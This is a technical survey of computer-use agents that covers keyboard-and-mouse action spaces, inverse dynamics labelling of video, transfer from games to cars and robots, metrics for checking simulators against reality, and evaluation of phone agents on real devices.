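A policy can't move to a new task if its actions don't exist there. Many older game agents chose from a list of actions made for a single game. *Game-TARS* (2025) instead uses three basic commands: mouseMove(dx, dy), mouseClick(button) and keyPress(keys). They work in a 3D game and in a word processor, so one policy can train on both. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, a game-playing agent built on the Gemini model, has a similar set of actions. It writes them as text, which a program converts into mouse clicks, small mouse movements and presses of any of 96 keys (*SIMA 2*, 2025).

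The same command can still have different effects. Moving the mouse to the right shifts a cursor on a desktop but turns the camera in a first-person game, and the distance depends on the sensitivity setting. *Learn from Move* (2026) tested whether one policy could handle both outside and first-person views. On dragging and selection tasks, policies trained on both views did as well as single-view specialists or slightly worse, losing at most four tasks in 150. On a rotation task, joint training helped with one of the two views. So one network can learn both kinds of control, but learning one did little to improve the other.

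A car has no keyboard, so engineers have to build software that connects a computer-use agent to its controls. Standard Intelligence, a small company in San Francisco, let its computer-use model FDM-1 steer a car by pressing arrow keys on a web page. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) takes a similar approach to four competitions in embodied AI, which concerns agents that act in physical or simulated 3D spaces. The team wrote a separate application for each competition, and a single agent operated all four with the same keyboard and mouse actions. Engineers who write such software make some of the control decisions in advance. For example, if one key press turns the wheel by a fixed amount, they have already decided how sharply the car can turn.

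### Inferring actions from unlabelled video

Most online video shows what happened on a screen but not which keys the person pressed. An inverse dynamics model fills in the missing actions. A policy has to choose a_t from the history h_t alone, while an inverse dynamics model estimates

P(a_t | o_1, …, o_T),

using images from after the action as well as before it. This is a much easier problem. Before a "K" appears in a document, the next key could be almost anything, but afterwards there is little doubt.

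Engineers record people's screens and inputs together and use the recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, which infers the inputs from the video. The model then labels a much larger collection of video with actions, and a policy learns to predict those actions from past images only. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes how Video PreTraining, a 2022 project, used this method in Minecraft to produce an agent that could mine diamonds.

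*D2E* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the later images help the model predict mouse and keyboard actions. Without them, the correlation between predicted and actual sideways mouse movement was only 0.11, and the model got 39% of keyboard events right. With an extra tenth of a second of video, the correlation rose to 0.80 and keyboard accuracy to 73%.

For desktop software, *Watch and Learn* (2025) compares two consecutive screenshots and infers the type of action, its coordinates and any typed text. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) works from continuous video, so it must also find when each click, drag or scroll began and ended. A copy command, however, usually changes nothing on screen until the user pastes. The labelling model in Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* therefore processes all the frames together, first labelling the actions it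 predicts with the highest confidence and then the ambiguous ones.

*Pixels to Keys* (2026) describes further problems that arise in games. A camera may keep moving after the player releases the mouse, different keys may produce the same picture, and steering has little visible effect when a car is scraping along a wall. Mouse sensitivity also varies. On Battlefield 6, a game absent from its training data, the model from Choi and colleagues misjudged the size of mouse movements by a factor of more than three. A short labelled sample from the game almost eliminated this error, but keyboard accuracy reached only 53%, compared with 62% for a model trained on that game.

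### Controls and new data in three projects

To show that earlier training helps, a team needs a control, which is the same model given the same training on the new task but without the earlier stage. SIMA 2, FDM-1 and D2E differ in how close they come to having one.

| | SIMA 2 | FDM-1 | D2E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier training | Video games | Screen recordings | Video games |
| New task | Generated 3D worlds | Steering a real car | Robot arms and robot navigation |
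| Control without earlier training | In familiar games only | Yes, for predicting key presses | Yes |
| New data | The agent's own attempts, no human demonstrations | Less than an hour of driving | 208 demonstrations for the real arm |
| Evidence | Demonstrations, plus scores before and after practice | Offline comparison, plus a road demonstration | Measured comparison |

Only FDM-1 reached a car, and none of the three isolates what playing games adds to office work.

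### SIMA 2 in Genie 3 worlds

Google DeepMind trained SIMA 2 in seven commercial games and three research environments, first on recordings of human players and then by reinforcement learning. It came close to human performance on tasks in these environments. General knowledge of images and language was not enough to control a game character. Without the game training, Gemini Flash-Lite, the model inside SIMA 2, completed only 3.2% of tasks, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%.

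The team then tested SIMA 2 on games it had never played. In Minecraft, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for its predecessor, SIMA 1. But SIMA 1 was not built on Gemini, and there is a lot of material about Minecraft online. The team compared SIMA 2 with ordinary Gemini only in the ten training environments, so it is unclear how much of its success in unseen games came from playing other games.

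Genie 3, which Waymo later adapted for its driving simulator, generates photorealistic scenes that respond to a keyboard and mouse. SIMA 2 could navigate to named objects in these scenes without having trained in any of them. The team gives examples of this but no success rate.

A second experiment used Genie 3 for training. One Gemini model set a task based on the scene, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. SIMA 2 attempted it, and another Gemini model scored the video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. SIMA 2 then trained on its own scored attempts, all of them in urban scenes. Scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks in natural landscapes, such as walking to a red mushroom.

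This is evidence of transfer between settings, because the agent never practised in the landscapes. But Genie 3 generated both the practice and test settings, so any faults in how it shows movement were probably the same in both. The scores also seem to come from the kind of AI judge that supplied the training reward, so SIMA 2 may partly have learned what that judge scores highly. A separate test in the Viking survival game ASKA is less open to this objection. After similar practice there, SIMA 2 followed a person's instructions much further through the game than before and built a shelter within an hour.

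Game training also weakened some of Gemini's other skills. SIMA 2 scored 8.4% lower than the original model on a coding benchmark, 15.4% lower in mathematics and 19.5% lower in science. *SIMA 2* describes the losses as modest, but the largest could matter to someone who wants one agent for both games and office work.

The team hopes that these skills will eventually transfer to robots, though it has not tested SIMA 2 on one. Julian Togelius, a professor at New York University, is open to the idea but cautions in *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3* that "the real world is both harder and easier than video games". In October 2026, *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced a successor to Genie 3 with more advanced physics and more natural human motion. Better physics might help with skills that depend on it, such as braking, whereas SIMA 2's tasks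 in Genie 3 mostly involved finding the way to an object.

### FDM-1: from screen recordings to a car

Standard Intelligence trained its inverse dynamics model on 40,000 hours of recordings from paid contractors, then used it to label 11 million hours of screen video. FDM-1 learned from part of that video to predict the next key press or mouse movement. It works directly on video at 30 frames a second and did not start from a language model.

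The company checked the inferred labels by training models on them and on the contractors' true labels. Models trained on the inferred labels were better at controlling the mouse and handling interfaces generally, but their typing improved more slowly, probably because of labelling errors.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that engineers made the car's controls available through a website for the driving test. After fine-tuning on less than an hour of driving data, FDM-1 steered the car around a city block in San Francisco. That is very little data, but driving around one block is a far narrower task than general driving.

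The control model had the same video encoder, which turns images into numerical features, but lacked the training on screen recordings. Both models learned from the same driving data to predict whether the driver pressed left, right or neither. FDM-1 started at 50% accuracy, well above the control, and improved faster during training. This suggests that predicting people's actions on screens taught FDM-1 something useful for steering, beyond how to process images.

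The 50% figure is hard to judge. Guessing at random among three options would give 33%, but if the car went straight most of the time, always answering "neither" would score more than 50%. The comparison is also offline, and comma.ai's experiments showed that the policy with the lowest error on recorded driving can be the worst driver. Standard Intelligence gives no count of laps, interventions or failures on the road for either model. The demonstration shows that FDM-1 can steer a car, but not that training on screen recordings made it a better driver.

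Screen recordings also don't prepare a policy for delay. FDM-1 was trained without lag, so the company reduced the delay between image and action in its virtual desktops to 11 milliseconds, but better software can't similarly reduce the delay in a car's steering and brakes.

### D2E: from games to robots

In D2E ("Desktop to Embodied AI"), Choi and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on 259 hours of human play in 20 games. They trained a second version on the same data plus 1,055 hours of YouTube gameplay with inferred actions. They then fine-tuned both versions for robot tasks, along with a control model that had not been trained on the games.

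| Test | No game training | Human play | Human play and YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO (simulated robot arm) | 84.8% | 96.6% | 92.2% |
| LIBERO, long tasks only | 54.2% | 93.6% | 87.2% |
| Meta-World (simulated robot arm) | 19.9% | 25.0% | 24.8% |
| CANVAS (simulated navigation) | 75.3% | 75.3% | 83.3% |
| Real arm, moving a cube into a box | 70% | 80% | 80% |

Most of the LIBERO improvement came from long tasks. Each LIBERO score comes from a single training run, and the team fine-tuned for only a tenth of the usual number of steps. The control made almost no progress for about the first 1,000 of 15,000 steps, while the game-trained model improved immediately. Game training may therefore have given the model a head start that would shrink with longer fine-tuning. That would still be useful where robot data is scarce, but it would be a smaller benefit than a lasting gain in skill.

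The YouTube data helped with navigation but lowered the LIBERO score. Choi and colleagues suggest that handling objects requires precise examples, while navigation benefits more from variety. In CANVAS, the YouTube version improved mainly in an orchard and on a pavement. It did no better than the control on the street road, which is the scene closest to driving. On the real arm, success rose from 70% to 80%, but that is only three more successes in 30 attempts and could easily be chance.

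### Later robot experiments

*Game-Enhanced Embodied Learning with Event and Foresight Pretraining* (Zhou, Shan and colleagues, November 2026), a follow-up, used 223 hours of the same game recordings. It started with a model already designed for robots and trained it to predict both the player's next actions and the next second of video. After the same robot fine-tuning, the model completed 1,811 of 2,000 LIBERO attempts with the game training and 1,718 without it. The game training improved results on 24 tasks and worsened them on 10. Success at putting two mugs on their plates rose from 14 to 30 out of 50 attempts, but success at putting soup and tomato sauce in a basket fell from 42 to 24.

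The game-trained model also received 12,400 more training updates, so the gain may partly come from additional training, whether or not it involved games. The two LIBERO studies also found different patterns of improvement. In D2E, long tasks improved by 39.4 points and tasks with varied layouts by 1.4. In the follow-up, long tasks improved by only 2.4 points and varied layouts by 9.2. The starting models and fine-tuning differed, but if game training mainly improved planning over many steps, long tasks should have benefited most in both studies.

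*From Gameplay to Policy* (2026) provides stronger evidence from a real robot, the Unitree G1 humanoid. People played a game with their bare hands, and a model learned from the recordings where to touch objects and what state to aim for next. With this model's predictions and a few robot demonstrations, the G1 succeeded in 41 of 60 attempts, compared with 30 without the predictions. With the same design but no game training, it succeeded in only 28, so the improvement came from the games, not the extra network. But grasping an object by hand is much closer to what a robot gripper does than pressing a key in a game is to steering a car.

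## Measuring how closely a synthetic world matches the real one

Before training a policy in a synthetic world, a team needs to judge how closely that world matches the real one. The easiest checks compare images and the hardest compare outcomes on real devices, so a tester starts with appearance, then checks the effects of actions, and finally the decisions a policy makes. A simulator that fails an early check may not be worth testing further, but passing one is only weak evidence of a close match. In their survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*, Zeng and Dong (2026) warn that better images don't necessarily lead to safer driving.

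### Comparing pictures

The simplest check compares a generated image with the real image it should match. A common measure, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), passes both images through a neural network and calculates how much the network's internal features differ, with zero meaning no difference. Comparing features works better than comparing raw pixels, because shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change most of the pixel values but hardly changes what it shows.

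Goff and colleagues used LPIPS to test comma.ai's video simulator in two ways. In one test, they replaced each generated frame with the true one before generating the next, so errors couldn't build up. In the other, they fed the generated frames back in, as the simulator does during training. Compressing and decoding a real frame gave a score of 0.148, so a simulator that works with compressed frames can hardly score lower, however well it predicts the road.

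A synthetic frame can get a good LPIPS score despite a dangerous mistake. A distant pedestrian may cover a few dozen of the 32,768 pixels in a 128 × 256 frame, so deleting the pedestrian barely changes the score. LPIPS also penalises a frame that shows a different but equally realistic future, such as the car ahead changing lanes. It requires a matching real image, which doesn't exist for an invented screenshot.

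Without matching images, a tester can compare whole collections. The *AutoGUIWorld* team used maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. They turned each screenshot into 4,096 numbers by averaging the visual features that a Qwen model computes from it. A function k then scores the similarity of two screenshots, from 1 for identical ones down towards 0 for very different ones. If x and x′ are random real screenshots, and y and y′ are random generated ones,

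MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

The result is close to zero when screenshots resemble each other as much across the two collections as within them. A value of 0.1 means little by itself, so the team divided the distance by the typical distance between two real collections:

ρ = D(generated, ScaleCUA) / median D(real, real).

The comparison used ScaleCUA, a collection of real screenshots, because its resolution was closest to that of the generated ones. ρ is the distance between the generated screens and ScaleCUA divided by the distance between two real collections, so a value below 1 means the generated screens were closer to ScaleCUA than the real collections were to each other. Across four kinds of screen, ρ ranged from 0.59 to 1.24. It was below 1 for Windows and macOS, 1.14 for web pages and 1.24 for Ubuntu.

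These numbers depend on the choice of reference. The generated Ubuntu screenshots had a ratio of 1.99 when compared with a different collection of real ones. For Windows and macOS, the team had only one pair of real collections to set the scale. When they repeated the test with features from another network, DINOv2, the generated Ubuntu screenshots were again further from the real ones than any two real collections were from each other.

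### Why a classifier can still tell them apart

Another test trains a classifier to recognise which collection a screenshot came from. Its AUC is the probability that it rates a random generated screenshot as more likely to be generated than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the *AutoGUIWorld* test, the AUC was about 1.00 for separating generated screenshots from real ones, but it was also between 0.95 and 1.00 for separating two real collections.

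A classifier can separate two collections of screenshots almost perfectly even when the MMD between them is small, because MMD depends on how much the collections differ overall, while a classifier needs only one difference that is always present. If every screenshot in one collection had a 24-hour clock and every screenshot in the other had a 12-hour clock, the clocks would barely affect the MMD, but a classifier could use them to label every screenshot correctly. Two collections of real screenshots can differ in the same way if the teams that made them used different screen resolutions, desktop themes or capture software. An AUC near 1 therefore shows that generated images differ recognisably from real ones, but the difference may or may not matter to an agent.

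The signature is slightly stronger in generated images than in real ones. The classifier's AUC on a real collection it hadn't trained on was 0.996 for Ubuntu, compared with 0.960 in the same test between real collections. The difference doesn't seem to lie in small details. For Ubuntu and Windows, the team compared small patches with similar brightness and detail, and the classifier could hardly distinguish generated text and icons from real ones (AUC 0.44 to 0.57).

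Layout may be part of the explanation. On Windows, buttons and other controls covered 35% of a generated screen but only 21% of a real one, although the generated screen had slightly fewer of them (142 compared with 154). If few of them overlap, the average generated control was about 1.8 times as large. *AutoGUIWorld* counts the wider coverage as an advantage, but larger controls are probably easier to click than those in real software.

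### Checking the effect of an action

To test action following, a tester commands a known movement and measures how much of it appears in the generated video. When Goff and colleagues commanded the half-metre drift over five seconds described earlier, the video showed slightly less movement than commanded. They measured the movement with a separate network, Pose Net, which estimates it from the images.

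Even a small shortfall could affect training. If the video shows only 45 centimetres of a 50-centimetre drift but the recommended action corrects all 50, the policy learns to steer back 50 centimetres whenever it sees a drift of 45. On a real road, its first correction would be about 11% too large, though it could adjust using later images.

Pose Net, the measuring network, makes errors too. On real video passed through comma.ai's compressor, it misjudged sideways speed by an average of 0.044 metres per second. If all the errors were in the same direction, they would add up to 22 centimetres over the five-second test. Random errors would mostly cancel over the test's 1,500 rollouts, but if Pose Net tends to underestimate unusual movements, the simulator responds better than the test suggests. Pose Net is much less accurate for forward speed, with an average error of 0.46 metres per second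 on original video and 0.59 on compressed video, so it might miss a modest fault in how the simulator shows braking.

### Consistency over many steps

The phone benchmark *GUI-CC* applies the hidden-state test described earlier: one plausible series of states must explain every screen and allow every action.

The benchmark has two parts. The first uses 500 recorded phone sessions. The simulator starts from the real opening screen and receives the person's actions one by one, but must generate each new screen from its own earlier output. The score is L/T, where T is the number of recorded actions and L is the number that work before one fails. If the fourth of ten taps needs a "Share" button that the simulator hasn't drawn, the score is 3/10.

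In the second part, an agent running on GPT-5.5 chooses its own actions in 200 tasks across 30 apps. People first checked in an Android emulator that each task was possible. The score is the share of milestones the agent reaches in the right order. The table gives scores out of 100 for five of the simulators. "With history" means the simulator also received up to three earlier screens and actions.

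| Simulator | Usable-looking screens (first part) | Recorded actions supported | Milestones reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 99.9 | 16.7 | 43.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with history | 99.6 | 16.4 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.5, with history | 99.4 | 15.3 | 70.9 |
| Code2World, with history | 96.0 | 9.5 | 32.2 |
| Flux.2-dev | 94.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Nearly all the screens looked usable, but even the best simulator supported only about a sixth of the recorded actions before one became impossible. The agent in the second part probably got further because it could adapt to whatever the simulator drew, while a recorded tap needs a particular target. GPT-5.5's large lead in that part deserves some caution, because the same model was the simulator, the agent and the judge, and it had no such lead with recorded actions.

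Giving a simulator more history made its screens look more consistent but helped less with tasks. For Code2World, a model that writes each screen as web-page code, the score for preserving relevant content rose from 21.7 to 38.0, but the share of recorded actions it supported rose only from 9.1 to 9.5. The benchmark's team also examined 200 failed runs by hand. In about 42%, the simulator lacked knowledge of how the app or Android works, such as what a search bar does. In 33%, a small early error grew as the simulator built on it. The remaining 25%, the only group that a better memory would directly address, lost something that should have persisted, such as typed text or a saved item.

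The AI judge also tends to overlook errors such as an old search query or a wrongly selected item if the layout seems reasonable. Scoring against recorded actions can unfairly penalise a simulator for inventing a plausible list of search results that lacks the one the person tapped.

### Replaying simulated actions for real

A more direct test is to take the actions that worked in a simulator and try them in the real environment. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, did this with language models that imitate text-only environments. An agent attempts a task in the simulator, and the team replays its actions in the original environment. The consistency ratio is

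CR = S_replay / S_real,

where S_replay is the success rate of the replayed actions and S_real is the agent's success rate when it works in the real environment from the start. The table gives results for a simulator built on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, with the ratio averaged over seven agents.

| Environment | Next responses predicted exactly | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 99.9% | 0.96 |
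| SciWorld (science experiments) | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (adventure games) | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 79.1% | 0.67 |

The simulator predicted more responses exactly in WebShop than in TextWorld, but its WebShop runs transferred much less well. An inexact TextWorld response may describe the right situation in different words. In WebShop, the simulator has to invent search results, and an agent can't buy an invented product in the real environment. When Li and colleagues started the simulation from real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

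The ratio also depends on the agent, so a ratio measured with one agent may not apply to another. Weaker agents take actions that are rare in the simulator's training data, so the simulator predicts the results less accurately. In SciWorld, a simulator trained only on GPT-4o's runs had a ratio of 0.49 for the weaker GPT-4o-mini. Training on the same number of runs from four different agents raised it to 0.81, although GPT-4o-mini was not among them.

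The ratio compares totals, so it can hide disagreement about individual tasks and can even exceed 1. In *Beyond State Consistency*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a small Qwen agent on 200 WebShop tasks. The agent completed 29 in the real environment and its replayed actions completed 24, a ratio of 0.83. But only 10 tasks succeeded both times. The team therefore prefers a pairwise ratio, the share of real successes that remain successful after replay, which was about 0.34 here.

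### Comparing decisions one at a time

Similar pictures or text matter only if they lead an agent to the same decision. To test this directly, Huang and colleagues show a fixed reference agent the real and the simulated version of the same situation. They measure how likely the agent is to choose the action recorded next:

R = −|ℓ_sim − ℓ_real|,

where ℓ is the average log-probability of each word fragment in that action. A score of zero means that the simulation makes the action neither more nor less likely.

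To compare the decision-based measure with others, the team deleted parts of the text that the environment returned. BERTScore, a standard measure of text similarity, gave 0.97 when the deleted part was the object the agent needed, but only 0.86 when it was irrelevant material. The harmful deletion scored higher because it left more of the text intact. The decision-based measure, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, gave 0.10 for the harmful deletion and 0.76 for the deletion of irrelevant material. Because this measure uses only one recorded action and one reference agent, it can miss a change that would make another agent act differently.

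*RealEngine* (2025) similarly tested driving policies on real camera images and then on simulated images of the same scenes. The scores of the planned paths differed by only about 1%. However, the comparison included only scenes with scores above zero. A path that causes a collision scores zero, so the 1% figure leaves out some of the most important cases. The test is also open-loop, so small differences cannot build up.

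### Ranking policies and predicting their failures

Developers often use a simulator to choose between versions of a policy, so they need it to rank them correctly. Suppose that policy i scores x_i in reality and y_i in simulation. The Pearson correlation, r, measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. *SimFoundry* (2026), a robotics project, also uses the mean maximum rank violation. For N policies, this is

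MMRV = (1/N) Σ_i max_j |x_i − x_j| · [simulation puts i and j in the wrong order],

where the bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false. Swapping two policies that really succeed 60% and 61% of the time adds little to the total, while swapping policies at 40% and 80% adds a lot.

*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* reports correlations of −0.88 for dangerous lane changes and −0.84 for late braking across the six driving policies that Xiaomi's simulator ranked correctly. The correlations are presumably negative because a higher score means more faults in one test and fewer in the other. With only six policies, a standard 95% confidence interval for the stronger correlation is wide, running from about −0.24 to −0.99.

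A simulator can rank policies correctly and still give wrong estimates of how well they perform. If every policy had exactly half as many crashes in simulation as in reality, the simulated and real counts would be perfectly correlated. In Huang and colleagues' TextWorld tests, the original simulator ranked agents much as the real environment did, with a correlation of 0.85. But it recorded 85 successes in 200 tasks for the weakest agent, which completed none in the real environment. Training the simulator with the decision-based measure reduced these false successes to 19.

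In *Keep or Roll Back?*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) road-tested a published driving policy whose score in simulation had risen after reinforcement learning. They ran the versions from before and after that training in a full-size electric van, without telling the safety driver which was which. In all six pairs of drives, the later version got further into a left-hand curve. If the two versions were equally good, the chance of that would be 1 in 64. Neither version completed the curve, so the improvement in simulation predicted which version was better but not whether either could get through the curve.

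Rankings can also change from one place to another. The same team produced 15 new versions of a simulated driving policy that scored worse than the original in Boston, which they had kept out of training. Eight of these would still have passed a perfectly accurate test on scenes from the training cities. Testers should therefore compare policies in places that resemble where they will be used.

A simulator can be too hard as well as too easy. In *Cam2Sim* (2026), a driving system failed a scenario in all three runs in an ordinary simulator. It completed all three when the simulator used images from a reconstruction of the real scene, and its path was closer to the one it had taken on the real road. The ordinary simulator's images probably caused the failures, although one scenario can't show how common such failures are.

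A synthetic world used for training can also be judged by whether an agent's improvements last outside it. The MobileGym team measured this as the share of a training gain that its agent kept on real phones.

### Correcting simulated results with a few real runs

Real tests are slow and expensive, but a few of them can correct the results of many simulated ones. The tester runs n scenarios both in reality and in simulation. Let F_i be 1 if real run i fails and 0 otherwise, and let G_i be the same for its simulated partner. G′_j records the result of each of N further simulated runs. The corrected failure rate is the simulated mean plus the mean paired difference:

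(1/N) Σ G′_j + (1/n) Σ (F_i − G_i).

Suppose a policy fails in 2.0% of 10,000 simulated runs. In 200 paired scenarios, it fails in 5.0% of the real runs and 3.0% of the simulated ones. The corrected estimate is 2.0% + (5.0% − 3.0%) = 4.0%. This is lower than the 5.0% from the real runs alone because the paired scenarios were also harder than average in simulation.

The precision depends on whether the same scenarios fail in both settings. Suppose that the 200 pairs divide as follows:

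| | Real run fails | Real run succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated run fails | 5 | 1 |
| Simulated run succeeds | 5 | 189 |

The simulator and the real setting agree in 97% of pairs. Because most runs succeed, they would still agree in 92% of pairs if they had no failures in common. The share of real failures that the simulator predicted, only 5 of 10, is more revealing.

The paired difference is 1 in five cases, −1 in one case and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 6/200 − 0.02² = 0.0296. The standard error of the corrected estimate is

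√(0.0296/200 + 0.02 × 0.98/10,000) ≈ 0.012,

or about 1.2 percentage points. The real runs alone have a standard error of about 1.5 points, and it would take almost 320 of them to match the corrected estimate. Even so, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6% to 6.4%.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a more general version of this correction, which multiplies every simulated result by a weight β. Setting β to 1 gives the formula above. With the best choice of β, the variance is that of the real runs alone multiplied by

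1 − r²N/(N + n),

where r is the correlation between paired results. In the example, r is about 0.63 and the best β is about 0.79. The estimate becomes 4.2%, with almost the same standard error as before.

The team, most of whom work at NVIDIA, tested the method on real driving. They paired 138 drives through intersections and 75 around curves with runs in a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes. Simulated and real results had a correlation above 0.9 on both measures, the distance to the nearest vehicle and the average distance from the lane centre. Adding several hundred simulated runs cut the variance of the estimates by 70% to 83%. For the nearest-vehicle distance at intersections, the 138 pairs and the added runs gave an estimate as precise as 807 real drives alone would have.

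This is good evidence that a simulator can reproduce measurements of ordinary driving, but weaker evidence about unusual manoeuvres, because the same policy drove in both settings and the simulator reconstructed drives that the policy had already made. The method's usefulness also depends on the simulator. In a test with a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07, and 400 extra simulated runs reduced the variance by less than 1%. With β fixed at 1, the extra runs would probably have increased the variance.

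The correction assumes that the paired scenarios and the larger simulated set are random samples of the same conditions. Teams often choose their most difficult scenarios for real tests, which can bias the result. Luo and colleagues also caution that the method estimates averages, not rare extremes. If a policy crashes once in 10,000 drives, 200 pairs will almost certainly include no real crash. If they include no simulated crash either, the correction will be zero, and the tester will be reporting the simulator's uncorrected crash rate. Even if all 200 pairs agree, simulation and reality could plausibly disagree in up to about 1.5% of drives, which is 150 times the crash rate the tester wants to measure. This is one reason why legal tests of a simulator's credibility matter for driving.

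## Trying phone agents on real devices

Real phones are awkward for testing agents because logins expire, advertisements cover the screen, and even the same task can change between attempts. *AppSim-Bench* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows a live app offering different search suggestions to two agents with identical instructions.

### Preparing and running a trial

A team first installs the apps, logs in to test accounts and clears any permission prompts that would interrupt the first task. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (Cao, Duan and colleagues, 2026), from the phone maker Xiaomi, describes a control page that lets staff operate any phone from a web browser, so they can renew an expired login or pass a verification check by hand.

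The team then chooses tasks it can run safely. Cao and colleagues stop the agent at the final payment page. Alibaba's MAI-UI team, in *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), avoids tasks that depend on a particular past order, shopping cart or bank card, because nobody can reliably restore those conditions. When a task changes something, such as which accounts the user follows, a person has to undo the change before the next attempt.

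One attempt per task is weak evidence, since an agent may succeed once and fail the next time. Cao and colleagues average four runs of their own agent. Evaluators also have to judge each recording and decide whether the agent or the phone caused a failure. The Alibaba team uses a vote of five AI judges, which it checked against human reviewers. Of 666 runs that the reviewers could classify, they blamed 29 on the environment, for example a network error or an expired login. The team excludes such runs from its scores, which is fair to the agent, but a user would still count them as failures.

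### MobileGym's imitation phone

Wu and colleagues built MobileGym so that an agent could practise without most of this work. It has 28 apps, of which 12 imitate everyday services, including WeChat, Alipay and Spotify, and 16 are system apps, such as a clock and a settings menu. Building them took about 60 person-days, with help from coding agents.

The apps keep everything an agent can change in one structured text record, separate from a large fixed collection of posts, products and maps. As with Echoverse's databases, a program can use this record to check tasks and reset the apps. The program can also detect changes that the task didn't call for. Each imitation phone needs about 400 MB of memory, roughly a tenth of what an Android emulator uses, and a single server ran 256 at once.

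The benchmark has 256 test tasks and 160 separate training tasks, all with variable details such as names and dates. If a task requires an answer, the agent types it into a form with labelled fields, so a program can check an answer such as 34 without interpreting a sentence.

The team trained Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, an open model with four billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. Training took ten steps, each with eight attempts at each of 12 tasks, for about 960 attempts in total. The reward was the share of a task's checks that the agent passed, with deductions for faults such as declaring success too early. On the 256 test tasks, the success rate rose from 9.4% to 22.2%. The agent improved most on the second-easiest of four difficulty levels (from 12.3% to 37.7%) and hardly at all on the hardest (from 0.3% to 1.2%).

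### The retained gain on a Redmi phone

Wu and colleagues then ran the original and trained models on a Redmi Note 12 Turbo with the real apps. They measured the retained gain, which is the real improvement divided by the simulated one:

retained gain = (real score after − real score before) / (simulated score after − simulated score before).

| 59 selected tasks | Before training | After training | Gain |
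|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation phone, average of four attempts | 33.9% | 76.7% | 42.8 points |
| Real phone, one attempt | 32.2% | 72.9% | 40.7 points |

On the real phone, the original model completed 19 of 59 tasks and the trained model completed 43, a gain of 40.7 percentage points. The retained gain is 40.7 / 42.8, or 95.1%.

These scores are much higher than 9.4% and 22.2% because the team used simulated results to choose the tasks. It had run both models four times on each of the 256 test tasks. In 26 tasks, the original model succeeded at most once and the trained one at least three times. Both succeeded at least three times in another 21, and 20 more fell in between. In the remaining 189, neither model succeeded more than once. The team took the 67 tasks in the first three groups and dropped eight that it couldn't reproduce safely or faithfully, such as those involving irreversible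 account changes. As a check, it tried 15 of the 189 on the real phone, and both models failed every one.

This selection makes sense for testing whether a gain transfers, since tasks that both models fail in simulation show no gain to transfer. But it means that 72.9% is not the trained agent's general success rate on a phone. If both agents had succeeded at the same rates on the eight dropped tasks as on the other 59, and had failed all 189 unselected tasks, the trained agent would have completed about 19% of the full test set on the real phone, compared with about 8% for the original.

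The 95.1% figure is also less precise than it looks, because each task was tried only once on a real device. One more or one fewer success would change it by four percentage points. Even if the trained model passed every task that the original passed, a standard 95% confidence interval for the real gain would run from about 28 to 53 points, or a retained gain of about 66% to 124%. A large part of the improvement probably survived on these tasks, but there is too little data to tell a small loss from none.

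The answer form also complicates the comparison, because the agent had to fill it in only in simulation. On 12 question tasks from the group with the largest gains, the original model scored 2.1% in simulation with the form and 25.0% on the real phone without it. Some of the simulated gain probably came from learning to use the form, which would make the gain retained on the real phone look smaller. On the other 47 tasks, the improvement was larger on the real phone than in simulation by about one task.

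The individual results are fairly trustworthy, because people reviewed all 118 recordings and corrected the AI judge's mistakes. One task was to post to a Reddit community that requires a topic label. The original model pressed the greyed-out "Post" button until it ran out of steps. The trained model pressed it twice, noticed an asterisk beside the label field, chose a label and posted. This requirement had not appeared in its training, so it seems to have learned something more general than a memorised route through the app.

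Wu and colleagues rightly call the trial an "existence proof" rather than a comprehensive study. It tested one small model on one phone, so it shows that practice in imitation apps can carry over, but not how often it does.

### Why a stronger model fails on live apps

The Alibaba team is more pessimistic, and its *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* describes the gap between simulation and reality as particularly severe on phones. The team wrote MobileWorld-Real, a set of 409 tasks for 104 live apps, mostly Chinese. Qwen 3.7 Plus, a general-purpose Alibaba model much larger than the one in the MobileGym trial, completed 72.7% of these tasks and 79.8% of those in AndroidDaily, a set of everyday tasks on real phones. The team reviewed every failure in both sets and sorted them by main cause.

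| Group | Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Weak execution (40.3%) | Not finding a function deep in an app | 19.5% |
| | Repeating an action that doesn't work | 14.3% |
| | Losing track of finished steps | 6.5% |
| Real-world conditions (52.0%) | Misreading the state of a page | 24.7% |
| | Pop-ups, paywalls, CAPTCHAs and blank pages | 18.2% |
| | Scroll wheels, sliders and date pickers | 9.1% |
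| Other | Mostly stopping too soon | 7.7% |

Misread pages often involve placeholder text. Many apps show a grey suggestion in an empty search box, which disappears when the user starts typing. Qwen 3.7 Plus mistakes the suggestion for text already entered and tries to delete it instead of just typing. There is nothing to delete, so nothing happens and the model tries again.

Date pickers cause a different problem. In a simulator, an agent can often set a date by tapping it or typing it in. A real phone may show a spinning wheel that the agent has to swipe by the right amount. The agent swipes the same distance every time instead of making each swipe shorter, as a person would, so it overshoots the date, swipes back and overshoots it in the other direction.

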